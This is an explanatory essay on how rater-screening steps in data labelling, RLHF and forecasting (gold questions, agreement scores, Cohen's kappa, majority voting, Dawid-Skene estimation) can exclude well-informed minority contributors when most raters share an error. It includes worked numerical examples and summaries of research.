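# How Rating, Feedback and Forecasting Systems Can Exclude Their Best-Informed Contributors

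## What the screening steps are and what being well informed means

Many organisations combine many people's judgements into a single answer. AI developers pay workers to label data and compare the outputs of language models, forecasting platforms average the probabilities their members submit, and bookmakers adjust their odds in response to the bets they take. Anyone whose judgement is included is a contributor, and a contributor who labels, scores or compares items is a rater, also known as an annotator or labeller. Organisers usually screen contributors because some are careless, confused or dishonest. Much of this screening is based on the assumption that an answer far from everyone else's is probably bad, which fails when the people who gave that answer know something the others don't.

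Suppose ten English speakers translate the German word *Gift*. Eight know little German and answer "present", because the word looks like the English "gift". The other two speak German and correctly answer "poison". A pipeline that keeps the majority answer will record "present" and discard the two correct answers as outliers. If the organisers also score raters by how often they match the others, each of the eight matches seven of the other nine and each German speaker matches only one, so the German speakers look like the worst raters. *Crowd & Prejudice* (Della Penna and Reid, 2012) describes a similar case, in which raters assume that a foreign word means whatever it sounds like in their own language. The eight have made a shared error, meaning a mistake that many contributors make because they rely on the same cue, and the two German speakers are an informed minority.

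### The steps of a typical pipeline

Data labelling has the fullest record of how organisers screen people. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2023) examined 591 papers that introduced text datasets, 314 of which reported human annotation or validation. Few projects use every step, but the steps tend to come in the same order.

Many projects begin with a qualification test. Applicants label a few items, and the organisers compare the labels with known answers or ask an expert to judge them. The test is meant to catch people who have not read the instructions or who lack the skill. Only 24% of workers passed the three-task test for *Answer Consolidation* (2022), a dataset in which workers grouped sentences that give the same answer to a question.

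Once the work has begun, organisers can hide gold questions among the ordinary items. These are test questions with answers fixed in advance, and they catch raters who passed the entry test and then stopped trying. *Best Practices for Managing Data Annotation Projects* (2020) recommends that gold questions make up at least 5% of the work and look just like the other items. Good gold answers are expensive because they usually require experts, and *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (2023) warns that a small set can give a misleading picture of a rater. Even with 100 gold questions, a rater who gets three in four right over the long run will, by chance, score below 70 about one time in ten.

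Gold questions also screen people wrongly if the person who wrote the answers made a mistake. If the organisers had entered "present" as the answer for *Gift*, the German speakers would fail a question that, with "poison" as the answer, would have helped the organisers identify them as the people to trust.

Speed and attention checks are meant to catch people who are not reading. Organisers may discard answers with implausible completion times, though Klie and colleagues found this in only 3% of the papers with human annotation. An attention check has an answer that is obvious to anyone who reads the question. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) collected preferences between AI responses, and one of its checks might ask for a science essay and offer one essay alongside responses about a Mediterranean cruise, a recipe and a joke. Such checks made up 9.4% of the training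 tasks, and the organisers removed more than 350 raters who failed several quality or performance checks. Expertise makes almost no difference to how people answer such questions, so these checks are unlikely to exclude an informed minority. They are also weak evidence of good work, since raters can recognise an attention check, pass it and still do the real task badly.

The agreement score compares each rater with the others. Klie and colleagues describe it as an alternative to gold questions, in which organisers who have no known answers measure how far a rater departs from the majority vote. People who click at random or misread the instructions will usually score low. Organisers may then use the scores to drop answers that lie far from the centre of the pool (outlier removal), or to keep only the answers or people that match the others closely enough (agreement filtering). Of the papers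 that Klie and colleagues examined, 13% reported removing raters and 9% reported filtering by agreement.

Finally, the organisers combine the remaining answers into one label by majority vote, or into one number by averaging. This cancels out scattered individual mistakes. A majority vote doesn't remove any contributors, but two correct votes out of ten have no effect on the label. Klie and colleagues repeat an earlier warning that majority voting can override valid minority views.

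More recently, *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to extract the reported procedures for 2,667 annotation tasks in computational linguistics. Researchers reported filtering after collection for 23.9% of tasks from 2022 to 2025, down from 28.1% in the previous four years. They reported majority voting for 12.0%, a ruling by an expert for 2.2%, and votes weighted by reliability for 0.1%. Many may have filtered without mentioning it. The filtering figure is also uncertain because when pairs of human readers coded the same papers, their agreement on that item was not far above chance.

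### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

Raw agreement is the share of items to which two raters gave the same label. It flatters people who label the same way by accident, which happens often when one label is much more common than the other. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement that chance alone would produce, then

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and a kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance.

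Two raters mark 100 comments as harmful or harmless. Both choose "harmful" for 10 comments and "harmless" for 80, and they differ on the remaining 10, five in each direction. Raw agreement is 0.90. Each rater used "harmful" 15 times and "harmless" 85 times, so two people labelling at random in those proportions would agree on 0.15 × 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.745 of the comments. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745), or about 0.61.

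A score of 0.61 counts as "substantial" agreement on one well-known scale, but stricter authorities want 0.8. Klie and colleagues point out that such boundaries are arbitrary and have no theoretical foundation. Projects still use them to decide who gets work. *Can LLMs Follow the Pulse of a Crisis?* (2026), for example, admitted only raters who reached a kappa of 0.65 for its set of comments on Bangladesh's July Uprising.

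Kappa is also symmetrical. In the example, it would be 0.61 whether the first rater or the second was right about all ten disputed comments. A low kappa between one person and a group therefore doesn't show which of them is mistaken. Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, conclude that high agreement is neither necessary nor sufficient for good labels. Two raters who always give the wrong answer to a yes-or-no question have a perfect kappa. If one label makes up 95% of each rater's answers, two raters who agree on 90% of the items have a kappa of about −0.05, slightly worse than chance.

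### Four ways to lose a contributor

An informed contributor can disappear from the result in four ways, and some are much easier to detect than others.

Item-level removal deletes a person's answer to one question but keeps the person in the pool. Some projects remove the whole disputed item. *Answer Consolidation* kept only the sentences on which all workers agreed, 24,006 of 37,588. That rule would remove *Gift* from the dataset, along with both the wrong translation and the right one. The data would contain fewer errors, but also fewer of the questions on which knowledge makes a difference.

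Contributor-level removal removes a person and discards all their answers. For *MultiProSE* (2025), an Arabic dataset labelled for propaganda, sentiment and emotion, one of the researchers wrote the gold answers, and a rater whose trust score fell below 70% lost every annotation they had submitted, including the correct ones. The organisers of the Bangladesh project instead paused raters who fell below the threshold, retrained them, let them qualify again, and reviewed the affected batches. Retraining keeps the rater, but if the organisers' own answer is wrong, it teaches the rater to repeat it.

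Down-weighting keeps all the answers but counts some of them for less. The organisers estimate each rater's reliability, called a rater-quality score, and weight the votes by it. If the eight raters in the translation case each have a weight of 1 and the two German speakers each have 0.2, "poison" receives 0.4 votes against 8. Both correct answers remain in the raw file, where an outsider can find them.

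The contributor may also leave, or start giving the same answers as the others. Della Penna and Reid model the second possibility as a game. Every rater receives a shared "prejudice", a signal unrelated to the true label, and informed raters also receive a signal related to the label. All of them want the organisers to see them as informed, because that keeps them employed, but the organisers can judge them only by how much they agree with each other. If everyone else reports the prejudice, an informed rater does best to report it too, since a truthful answer would look like incompetence. This is an equilibrium, meaning that no single rater gains by departing from it. In another equilibrium, informed raters tell the truth, and the model does not determine which of the two will arise. A modest amount of gold data removes the equilibrium in which raters report the prejudice, because their reports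 then contradict known answers.

Della Penna and Reid did not test the model on people. An experiment in *The Crowd Classification Problem* (2021) gives some idea of how readily people go along with a majority. Subjects answered a question alone and then saw simulated answers from other participants. When most of the others disagreed with them, 30% of subjects switched, compared with 4% when most agreed. When nine out of ten disagreed, more than half switched. The result does not measure the incentive in the model, because raters usually cannot see one another's answers and some of these subjects may have honestly changed their minds.

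Losses are hardest to detect when raters conform, because their dissenting answers never enter the data. The same happens when raters leave, and they don't always leave by choice. Many platforms let organisers require that a minimum share of a rater's previous work was accepted, so rejected answers on one project can shut a rater out of the next. Klie and colleagues found this filter in 26% of papers with human annotation.

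### How human comparisons train a reward model

Rater screening matters for AI partly because developers use human judgements to adjust language models, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps. Developers begin with a model that can follow instructions. They then collect human preferences, typically by showing raters two responses to the same prompt and recording which one they choose, and use these choices to train a second model, the reward model, to give any response a numerical score. Finally, they train the language model to produce responses that score highly. The usual reward model uses the gap between two scores to calculate the probability that a person would choose the higher-scoring response. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 2 gives about 88%. Training adjusts the reward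 model's scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. RLHF is now one of several training stages, which also include training on example answers and on tasks whose results a computer can check.

Screening changes what the reward model learns. Suppose eight raters prefer response A, while two have noticed a factual error in it and prefer response B. If the data include all ten comparisons, the best-fitting gap between the two scores is about 1.4, which predicts an 80% preference for A. If the organisers delete the two dissenting comparisons, or replace all ten with the majority's choice, nothing in the data on this pair limits the gap, and training keeps pushing A's score further above B's. Response A scores higher in both cases, but only the full data preserve a sign that something might be wrong with it.

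### Knowledge, values and the role of the rater

A contributor is well informed about a question if the question has an answer and they are more likely than most of the pool to get it right. The definition applies to a person and a question together, because someone who knows German may know nothing about drug doses. Disagreeing with the pool does not by itself make someone well informed, since a lone dissenter may be wrong.

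Many questions that raters face have no answer in this sense, and for those questions the case for a filter depends on the raters' role. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles. Under extension, raters try to answer as the system's designers would, so the designers may overrule them at will. Under evidence, raters give the designers independent evidence about the facts or about what a community thinks. Under authority, raters have some right to decide how the system behaves because they represent the public, as a kind of "mini-legislature". Coyne argues that raters in this third role must be a random or representative group, and that the developer must probably have agreed to be bound by their decisions.

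The same filter can serve one of these roles and defeat another.

| Role of the raters | Removing those who depart from the designers' answers | Removing those who depart from the other raters |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | Suitable | Suitable if most raters have understood the designers |
| Evidence about facts | Suitable if the designers' answers are correct | Suitable unless many raters share an error |
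| Evidence about a community's views | Unsuitable | Unsuitable, since the spread of views is the thing to measure |
| Authority | Unsuitable | Unsuitable, since it silences people with a right to be heard |

The table gives agreement among raters less weight as evidence about facts than Coyne does. Coyne accepts agreement measures for factual questions because convergence suggests that raters are tracking a real standard, but the eight translators agreed because they all relied on a resemblance between two words. Coyne also recommends selecting raters for expertise on factual questions, which offers better protection against this kind of error.

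Coyne's examples show that one project can involve several of these roles. Checking whether a stated medication dose is correct calls for evidence about facts, while judging whether it is offensive to repeat words from popular songs calls for evidence about a community's views. Whether a chatbot sounds excited or neutral is largely for its designers to choose. Coyne treats whether it should say who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer as a matter for authority, even though there is a factual answer to who won. A single comparison between two responses can also involve several roles. One rater might pick a response because its dose is right and another because it sounds warmer, but their choices look the same in the data.

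An organiser therefore cannot tell from an unusual label alone why it is unusual. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) notes that disagreement may reflect real differences of opinion, an ambiguous task, or raters who are better or worse informed than the rest, and that filters meant for spammers can instead remove people with minority opinions. *NUTMEG* (2025) reports that, in simulations where two groups of raters disagree systematically, standard models can lead an organiser to mistake good raters for poor ones. For *CEI* (2026), a test of how well language models understand implied meaning, the organisers treated low kappa as a reason for expert review, not as proof of bad work.

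Informed dissent differs from a difference of taste in that some check could settle the matter. A dictionary would settle the question about *Gift*, and most of the eight would change their answer if they saw one, but no comparable check exists for the right tone of a chatbot. The same distinction applies to evidence about filters. A study in which a filter removes minority opinions on offensiveness has measured a loss of representation, which may be serious in itself. To measure a loss of knowledge, a study needs questions whose answers can be established independently of the vote.

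## When agreement with others indicates accuracy

On many factual questions, comparing raters with one another identifies the accurate ones. Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues (2019), in *How to detect high-performing individuals and groups*, proved that on yes-or-no questions more accurate people can be expected to agree more often with the rest of the pool. The proof assumes that the others are right more than half the time and that people make their mistakes independently. They found the same pattern among radiologists, dermatologists, forecasters and students. Their work is the best argument for filtering raters by agreement, but such filtering can go wrong when either assumption is false.

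### Why accurate people agree more often

A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so two people agree on it when both are right and also when both are wrong. If one is right with probability p_i and the other with probability p, and their mistakes are independent, the probability that they agree is

p_i × p + (1 − p_i) × (1 − p)

A third person has accuracy p_j. Their rate of agreement with the person at p, minus that of the first person, whose accuracy is p_i, is (p_j − p_i) × (2p − 1). If p is above one half, the more accurate of the two therefore agrees with the person at p more often. This means that agreement with anyone who is right more than half the time can be used to compare other people's accuracy.

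Organisers may not know whether a particular person is a good yardstick, so they compare each rater with everyone else and take the average. In a pool of N people, i and j each have N − 1 comparisons. N − 2 of these are with the same people, and the last is with each other, which adds the same amount to both averages. The expected gap between their averages is therefore

E(S_j) − E(S_i) = (p_j − p_i) × (N − 2)/(N − 1) × (2p̄ − 1)

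where S is a person's average agreement with the others and p̄ is the average accuracy of the pool without i and j. When the rest of the pool is nearly always right, the gap in agreement is almost as large as the gap in accuracy. It shrinks to nothing as p̄ falls to one half. Below one half it changes sign, and the more accurate person gets the lower score.

Suppose a pool has one expert who is right 90% of the time and ten other people who are each right 60% of the time. The expert agrees with each of the ten on 58% of questions. Any two of the ten agree with each other on 52%, so each of them has an average agreement of about 53%, including with the expert. The expert has the highest average, but a gap of 30 percentage points in accuracy has shrunk to about 5 points in agreement, which is easy to miss in a small sample. After 25 questions, the expert would score below any given one of the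 ten about one time in ten. After 100 questions, this would happen less than one time in a hundred.

If the ten others each have an accuracy of 0.4, the expert's average agreement is 0.42, while each of the others averages 0.51. The expert now ranks last, and a larger sample makes that ranking more certain.

Like a low kappa, these scores don't show who is mistaken. A person who is right only 10% of the time, in a pool with ten people who are each right 60% of the time, would also score 0.42, against 0.51 for each of the others. Kurvers and colleagues acknowledge that their method requires outside knowledge that people are right more often than not, and they think this is a reasonable expectation for most yes-or-no decisions. It is less reasonable for questions that organisers chose for being difficult or misleading.

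### Four datasets with known answers

Kurvers and colleagues tested the prediction on four existing datasets. They calculated each person's accuracy and average agreement with everyone else, ranked people on each measure, and compared the two rankings using a rank correlation. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Question | Contributors | Cases | Answers | Rank correlation |
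|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the mammogram call for further examination? | 101 radiologists | 155 | 15,655 | 0.56 |
| Is the skin lesion a melanoma? | 40 dermatologists | 108 | 4,320 | 0.83 |
| Will the geopolitical event happen? | 90 forecasters | 94 | 8,460 | 0.84 |
| Which of two US cities has more inhabitants? | 99 students | 1,000 | 99,000 | 0.84 |

All the answer keys were independent of the contributors' votes. Follow-up records showed which women had received a cancer diagnosis within 12 months and which had remained free of cancer for two years. A panel of pathologists had examined tissue from every skin lesion. Forecasts were checked against whether the events had happened, and answers about city sizes were checked against the census.

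The scores could also be used to choose contributors. Kurvers and colleagues ranked people by their agreement with others on some cases, then checked the accuracy of the top 50%, 25% or 5% on other cases. The selected contributors were more accurate than average in every dataset, and 20 to 30 answers per person were enough to separate good contributors from poor ones. Groups of three whose members agreed with one another more often also gave more accurate majority votes. This conflicts with the common advice to make groups as diverse as possible, at least if diversity means giving different answers.

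The reason seems to be that accurate people gave similar answers, while inaccurate people differed even from one another. There are many ways to misread an image of a skin lesion, and the dermatologists who made mistakes made them on different images. Scattered mistakes like these reliably lower a person's agreement score.

The weaker result for mammograms may arise because the two measures weight cancers differently. Only 27 of the 155 women had cancer, so agreement depends mostly on how radiologists judged the healthy women, whereas the accuracy measure gave the cancers as much weight as all the healthy cases together. A radiologist who recalls more women than colleagues do, and so catches more cancers, could rank high on accuracy but low on agreement.

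These are strong results for organisers who have no gold questions. However, average accuracy in the four pools was well above chance, and three of them consisted of trained professionals or of volunteers who completed all 94 forecasts. The results do not show what happens when the same cue misleads most of a pool.

### When the others share an error

Suppose the ten people in the earlier example are still right 60% of the time, but all rely on the same cue and so always give the same answers. The expert, whose mistakes are unrelated to theirs, still agrees with each of them on 58% of questions. Each of the ten now agrees with the other nine on every question, which raises their average agreement, including with the expert, to about 96%. An organiser who drops whoever has the lowest average agreement therefore drops the expert, even though the pool's average accuracy is 63%.

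Much weaker dependence can have the same effect. The expert falls behind once each pair of the ten agrees on more than 58% of questions, compared with 52% if their mistakes were independent. This takes a correlation of only 0.125 between their mistakes, where 0 means the mistakes are independent and 1 means the ten are always right or wrong together.

Contributors' decisions in the four datasets were moderately correlated, but the scores still predicted accuracy. Kurvers and colleagues also simulated groups of ten in which one randomly chosen member was an opinion leader, and the others matched the leader's pattern of right and wrong answers to varying degrees. Agreement still predicted accuracy in every setting where average accuracy exceeded one half, except the one with few questions and the maximum correlation.

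These simulations and the counterexample give different results because different people share the correlation. In the simulations everyone shares it, including the most accurate people, so all the agreement scores rise together, whereas in the counterexample the ten share it and the expert doesn't. Kurvers and colleagues likewise caution that the relationship can break down, even with average accuracy above one half, if correlations differ systematically between subgroups of people or cases. They found no sign of this in their data, but an informed minority is likely to be such a subgroup, because its members are right precisely when they don't rely on the cue that misleads everyone else.

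AI systems that judge the same items can have strongly correlated errors. In *Harnessing Disagreement* (2026), two AI agents triaged 82,332 test cases, and each was wrong on 19% to 20% of them. Both were wrong on 13.4% of cases, compared with the 3.8% expected if their errors were independent. The correlation between their errors was 0.61, far above the 0.125 that is enough to disadvantage the expert in the example. Of the system's 17,000 errors, 57.2% occurred where the agents agreed, so a human reviewer who looked only at disagreements would have missed most of them. The figures do not measure how many of these cases would also have misled an expert.

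Chang and Zhang (2026), in *Multi-Agent Screening*, proved that if all contributors depend on the same reading of each item, organisers cannot discover a shared error by analysing the answers more cleverly or by adding contributors. Their theorem concerns AI agents that screen documents for a human assessor, but the argument applies wherever the truth affects the answers only through the shared reading. The pattern of answers then depends on how contributors read the items, and is the same whether the reading is usually right or usually wrong. If the reading fully determines the answer, a pool that is always right and one that is always wrong could produce identical data.

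In the *Gift* example, the eight raters share such a reading, but the two German speakers do not. Once a filter removes the German speakers, the remaining answers contain no sign of a mistake. Chang and Zhang advise organisers to rate agents on the assessor's judgments of their work rather than on agreement, which "can reward shared bias".

### Questions with more than two answers

Mistakes can vary more when a question has many possible answers. If the eight raters had guessed the meaning of *Gift* at random, they might have given seven or eight different translations, and "poison", with two votes, could well have been the most common answer.

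Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) turned this into a precise condition in *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?*. Suppose the most popular wrong answer makes up at most 1/L of all wrong answers. Its share of all answers then cannot exceed 1/L, so agreement above 1/L guarantees, given enough answers, that the most common answer is right. If wrong answers are spread evenly over four alternatives, L is 4 and agreement above 25% is enough. If all the wrong answers are the same, as they always are on a yes-or-no question, L is 1 and no level of agreement guarantees that the most common answer is right.

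They measured L for three AI models that answer questions about images. A program drew each chart in eight styles without changing the data, so the correct answer was known and any disagreement came from the model. For charts on which a model's most common answer was wrong, the median L was between 1.33 and 1.50. Ruling out an error on the median chart of this kind would have required agreement above roughly 67% to 75%, and half of the charts required more. Calculating L requires the correct answers, so organisers can estimate it only on test items and must assume that it holds elsewhere.

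Khanbayov and Kurban also trained models on the models' own most common answers, which filters answers by agreement and feeds the result back into the model. Accuracy fell by varying amounts in all five runs, although published work on natural images had reported gains from similar training. They argue that agreement had been informative because the errors were scattered, and that training for agreement concentrates them.

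In *How wise is the crowd*, Pfänder, De Courson and Mercier (2025) tested whether agreement shows that an answer is accurate or that the person who gave it is competent. They simulated large numbers of people who gave either numerical estimates or one of several fixed answers. The simulated people answered independently, had no common bias and never did worse than chance. Under these conditions, answers that agreed were much more likely to be accurate, whatever the size of the group. Agreement was also always positively linked to competence, but the link ranged from very weak to very strong depending on how much competence varied in the population. If people are about equally competent, someone in the minority has probably just been unlucky. One unusual answer is therefore a poor reason to exclude a person, even when it is a good reason to doubt the answer.

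The simulations leave out shared errors by design. Such errors shift the centre of a pool of numerical estimates. If nearly everyone overestimates a quantity by 200, the average is about 200 too high, and a contributor who gives the correct figure looks like an outlier.

People seem to make some allowance for bias when they judge agreement. In six experiments with 1,197 British participants, Pfänder and colleagues found that participants trusted informants more when their answers agreed, but drew weaker conclusions if the informants were systematically biased. A system with a fixed agreement threshold doesn't adjust for such bias unless its organisers build in an adjustment.

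### Kind and wicked cases

How often a person agrees with others can indicate how accurate that person is overall, but agreement on a particular answer can still be misleading. Kurvers and colleagues call a case "kind" if the majority gets it right and "wicked" if only a minority does. In their four datasets, people who agreed more with others were more accurate on the kind cases, but not on the wicked ones. Selecting people by agreement therefore identified better contributors overall, but not those who could solve the cases most others got wrong.

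An item-level rule that keeps the majority answer always fails on a wicked yes-or-no case, because it deletes the correct answers. A contributor-level score combines many cases, so it can tolerate some wicked ones. Suppose an expert and ten other people answer 100 questions. On 80 of them, most people tend to be right, and on the other 20, most tend to be wrong. Within each set, mistakes are independent.

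| | 80 kind questions | 20 wicked questions | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the expert | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Accuracy of each of the ten | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Average agreement of the expert | 0.77 | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| Average agreement of each of the ten | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.66 |

The expert has the highest agreement score overall, so an organiser who removes people with low scores will keep the expert. An organiser who keeps the majority answer to each question will get most of the 20 wicked questions wrong and discard most of the expert's 14 or so correct answers to those questions.

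Whether the overall score protects the expert depends on the mix of questions. If more than 36% of them were wicked, the expert would score below the others, although the others would still be right about 62% of the time. The expert also needs an advantage on the kind questions to make up for the agreement lost on the wicked ones. A specialist who equals the others on kind questions and beats them on wicked ones will have a lower expected score, however few the wicked questions are. A contributor with rare knowledge of a narrow subject fits this description well.

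In *HALLMARK* (2026), a test of tools that check whether citations are genuine, three language models judged 132 citations. Eighty were fabrications from real incidents, and 52 were genuine papers whose labels the researchers had corrected after checking them against databases. The majority vote was right on 97.5% of the fabrications but only 32.7% of the genuine papers, so it would have repeated most of the mistakes the researchers had corrected.

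One of the three models, DeepSeek-V3.2, was right on 87.1% of all the citations, compared with 72.0% for the majority vote. Even if it identified every fabrication, it must have been right about at least 35 of the 52 genuine papers, while the majority was right about 17. The other two models therefore outvoted a correct answer on at least 18 papers. The test was hard because an earlier labelling had got all 52 papers wrong and the researchers counted "uncertain" as a verdict of fabrication. However, the answers could be checked against databases, so the result still shows that a majority sharing an error can outvote a better-informed minority.

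Confidence does not reliably distinguish kind cases, where the majority is correct, from wicked ones, where it is wrong. *How experts' own inconsistency relates to their confidence and between-expert disagreement* examined medical experts who diagnosed the same cases twice, months apart. Experts were more confident on cases where their colleagues agreed with one another, whether or not the majority was correct. When an expert had given two conflicting diagnoses, choosing the more confident one improved accuracy on kind cases and reduced it on wicked ones. To recognise a wicked case, organisers need other information, such as contributors' predictions of one another's answers, which the surprisingly popular method uses.

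### How much weight an expert should have

If organisers know how accurate each contributor is, they have no need to remove anyone who does better than chance. Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, set out the voting rule that makes a group most likely to be right on a yes-or-no question. Each vote has the weight

w = log(p / (1 − p))

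which is the logarithm of the odds that the voter is right. The rule assumes that voters make their mistakes independently and that both answers are equally likely at the outset. An independent vote from someone with accuracy p then multiplies the odds in favour of that answer by p / (1 − p), and taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition.

An expert with an accuracy of 0.9 has odds of 9 to 1, and a person at 0.6 has odds of 1.5 to 1. If five people at 0.6 disagree with the expert, their combined odds are 1.5 to the fifth power, or about 7.6, so the expert's answer is still more likely to be right. A sixth person raises the combined odds to about 11.4, which makes the group's answer more likely. Someone at 0.5 has a weight of zero, and anyone below 0.5 has a negative weight, so their vote is evidence for the opposite answer.

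In one example from Shapley and Grofman, two members of a group are each right 90% of the time and the other three are each right 60% of the time. A simple majority vote is right 87.7% of the time, which is less often than one of the best members deciding alone. Optimal weighting raises the group's accuracy to 92.7%. The two best members then decide when they agree, and the other three break the tie when they don't, so it is worth keeping even the weaker members.

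For a group made up of the expert and ten independent people with 0.6 accuracy, the rule's optimal weights give the right answer about 91% of the time, and a simple majority of all eleven gives it about 81% of the time. If the organisers remove the expert and settle ties among the other ten by tossing a coin, the majority is right 73% of the time.

All of this depends on the contributors answering independently. If the ten always give the same answer, each still has an accuracy of 0.6 and therefore a weight of about 0.41. Their combined weight is about 4.1, against the expert's 2.2, so the pool follows them on every question and is right only 60% of the time, even though the organisers have measured everyone's accuracy perfectly. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2013) describes independence as the only "truly restrictive" assumption behind the rule, since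 organisers can easily estimate whether one answer is more common than the other.

Shapley and Grofman suggest grouping voters whose choices may be correlated into blocs and treating each bloc as a single voter. The ten would then share a single weight of 0.41, the expert would prevail, and accuracy would return to 90%. To do this, organisers must know which contributors depend on the same cue. They can't infer this from high agreement alone, because people who are independently accurate also agree.

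When voters' answers are dependent, agreement can even indicate that they are wrong. Shapley and Grofman describe three voters, one of whom is certain to be wrong, though nobody knows which. If the other two are each right 90% of the time, a voter picked at random is right 60% of the time, but a unanimous answer is always wrong because it matches the answer of the voter who is certain to be wrong.

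Organisers also have to estimate each person's accuracy, which is difficult for the people who deserve the most weight. An expert with an accuracy of 0.9 will answer 20 out of 20 gold questions correctly about one time in eight, and the formula will then give them an infinite weight. For small samples, Berend and Kontorovich analyse a safer weight, the estimated accuracy minus one half. With accurate estimates, this rule would count an expert at 0.9 as four people at 0.6, while the optimal number is about 5.4. They note that the safer rule cannot make full use of a single highly competent expert. Without gold questions, organisers must estimate accuracy from the answers themselves, usually with iterative models that alternate between estimating the correct answers and estimating each person's accuracy.

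## Models that infer reliability from the answers alone

The best-known of these iterative models comes from medicine. When several doctors take the same patient's history, their records can conflict, and nobody may know which is correct. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each observer's error rates without knowing the correct record. Organisers now use their method and its successors to score raters without gold questions. However, these models score each rater using only the other raters' answers as evidence, so they share the weakness of agreement scores, and repeating the estimate can make it worse.

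### The Dawid-Skene method

Raykar and Yu (2011), in *Ranking annotators for crowdsourced labeling tasks*, describe the usual form of the method, which has four steps:

1. Take the majority answer to each question as its provisional label.
2. Estimate each rater's error rates by comparing their answers with the provisional labels.
3. Work out the labels again, giving more weight to raters with lower error rates.
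4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the labels stop changing.

Each rater has a separate error rate for each kind of mistake, because someone may rarely miss a harmful comment but often flag a harmless one. Let π_k be the share of items whose true label is k, and let θ_j(k, y) be the probability that rater j answers y when the true label is k. The probability that an item's label is k is then proportional to

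π_k × θ_1(k, y_1) × θ_2(k, y_2) × …

where y_1 and y_2 are the answers that raters 1 and 2 gave. Multiplying the terms assumes that raters make their mistakes independently.

This calculation can favor a minority answer. In an example from Passonneau and Carpenter, the correct label is A for 20% of items and B for 80%. Two raters answer A and a third answers B. The first rater answers A for 75% of the items whose correct label is A and 40% of those whose correct label is B. The second does so for 65% and 30%. The third answers B for 10% of A items and 80% of B items. Multiplying each label's frequency by the probabilities of the three answers gives 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.1 = 0.00975 for A and 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.0768 for B. The probability of A is therefore about 11%, although two of the three raters chose it.

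The method also works on real data. In *Comparing Bayesian Models of Annotation*, Paun, Carpenter and colleagues (2018) compared it with majority voting on four language datasets. The method made no difference on two of them and raised accuracy from 90% to 92% on the third. The largest gain, from 88% to 94%, came on data from an online game in which a few skilled players did most of the work and many weaker players did the rest. For 19 players known to be good, the method's accuracy estimates correlated at 0.99 with their real accuracy, compared with 0.65 for estimates based on majority labels. The method can therefore work with a few good raters among many poor ones, provided the poor ones make different mistakes.

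### How repeated estimation locks in a shared error

Suppose five raters answer ten yes-or-no questions. Three learned the subject from the same faulty textbook, so they give identical answers and get four questions wrong. The other two answer all ten correctly.

The three outvote the two on every disputed question, so the first provisional labels are the answers the three gave. Measured against these labels, each of the three scores 100% and each of the two scores 60%, although the true accuracies are 60% for each of the three and 100% for each of the two.

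The next step turns these scores into weights. This simplified example gives each rater a single accuracy and adds one right and one wrong answer to every record, so that a perfect score does not produce an infinite weight. Each of the three then has odds of 11 to 1 of being right, and each of the two has odds of 7 to 5, or 1.4 to 1. On a disputed question, the three have combined odds of 11 × 11 × 11 = 1,331, against 1.4 × 1.4 = 1.96 for the two. The wrong answer now leads by about 680 to 1, although the vote was only three to two. Later passes barely change this.

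The result depends partly on the starting point. If the organisers had started from the two experts' answers, the same procedure would have settled on the correct labels, but they have no reason to start there. Maximum likelihood, the usual criterion for choosing between two solutions, would not help them. It selects the solution under which the observed answers are most probable, and here it favours the wrong one by a factor of about 840. The correct solution implies 12 mistakes, four by each of three people, while the wrong one implies only eight, four by each of two people. Because the model assumes that people make mistakes independently, it treats 12 mistakes as less probable than eight, although the 12 all come from one textbook.

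Raykar and Yu propose a score for finding spammers, meaning raters whose answers have nothing to do with the truth. For yes-or-no questions it is

S = (α + β − 1)²

where α is the share of true "yes" items that a rater answers "yes" and β is the share of true "no" items that they answer "no". A spammer scores 0 and a perfect rater scores 1. If the labels and the disputed questions both divide evenly between "yes" and "no", the model gives the two experts a score of 0.04 and the other three a score of 1. An organiser who trusted these scores would dismiss the only people who knew all the answers.

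*Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (Berti-Equille, 2026) reports the same failure among AI agents. Thirteen agents answered 160 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test covering many academic subjects. Six agents ran on the same weak model and were each right 43% to 49% of the time, while four ran on a stronger model and were right 76% to 83% of the time. Majority voting was right on 62% of the questions and the Dawid-Skene method on 50%. The method's answers matched the most common answer among the six weak agents 98.8% of the time, and its ranking of the agents correlated at −0.62 with their real ranking. The same program did better than majority voting in simulations with independent agents, so the shared errors caused the failure.

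### Which gold questions reveal a shared error

Gold questions can correct the scores in the five-rater example, but only if the organisers choose questions on which the raters disagree. If they establish the answers to the four disputed questions independently, for example from a reliable reference work, the three raters in the majority score 0 out of 4 and the other two score 4 out of 4. Organisers may be tempted to use the six questions on which all the raters agree, because those answers seem safe and take no work to establish. But all five raters would pass all six, and the organisers would learn nothing about the four disputed questions.

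Unanimous answers can also be wrong. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine language models from seven model families judge how pairs of sentences relate to each other. The models agreed unanimously on 319 of 1,000 items, and 9.1% of those unanimous answers were wrong, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. The reference answers were majority votes of 100 people, so the models may have been right on some of the items counted as errors. But if organisers had used the 319 items as gold questions, with the models' answers as the key, anyone who gave the reference answer would have been marked wrong on about 29 of them.

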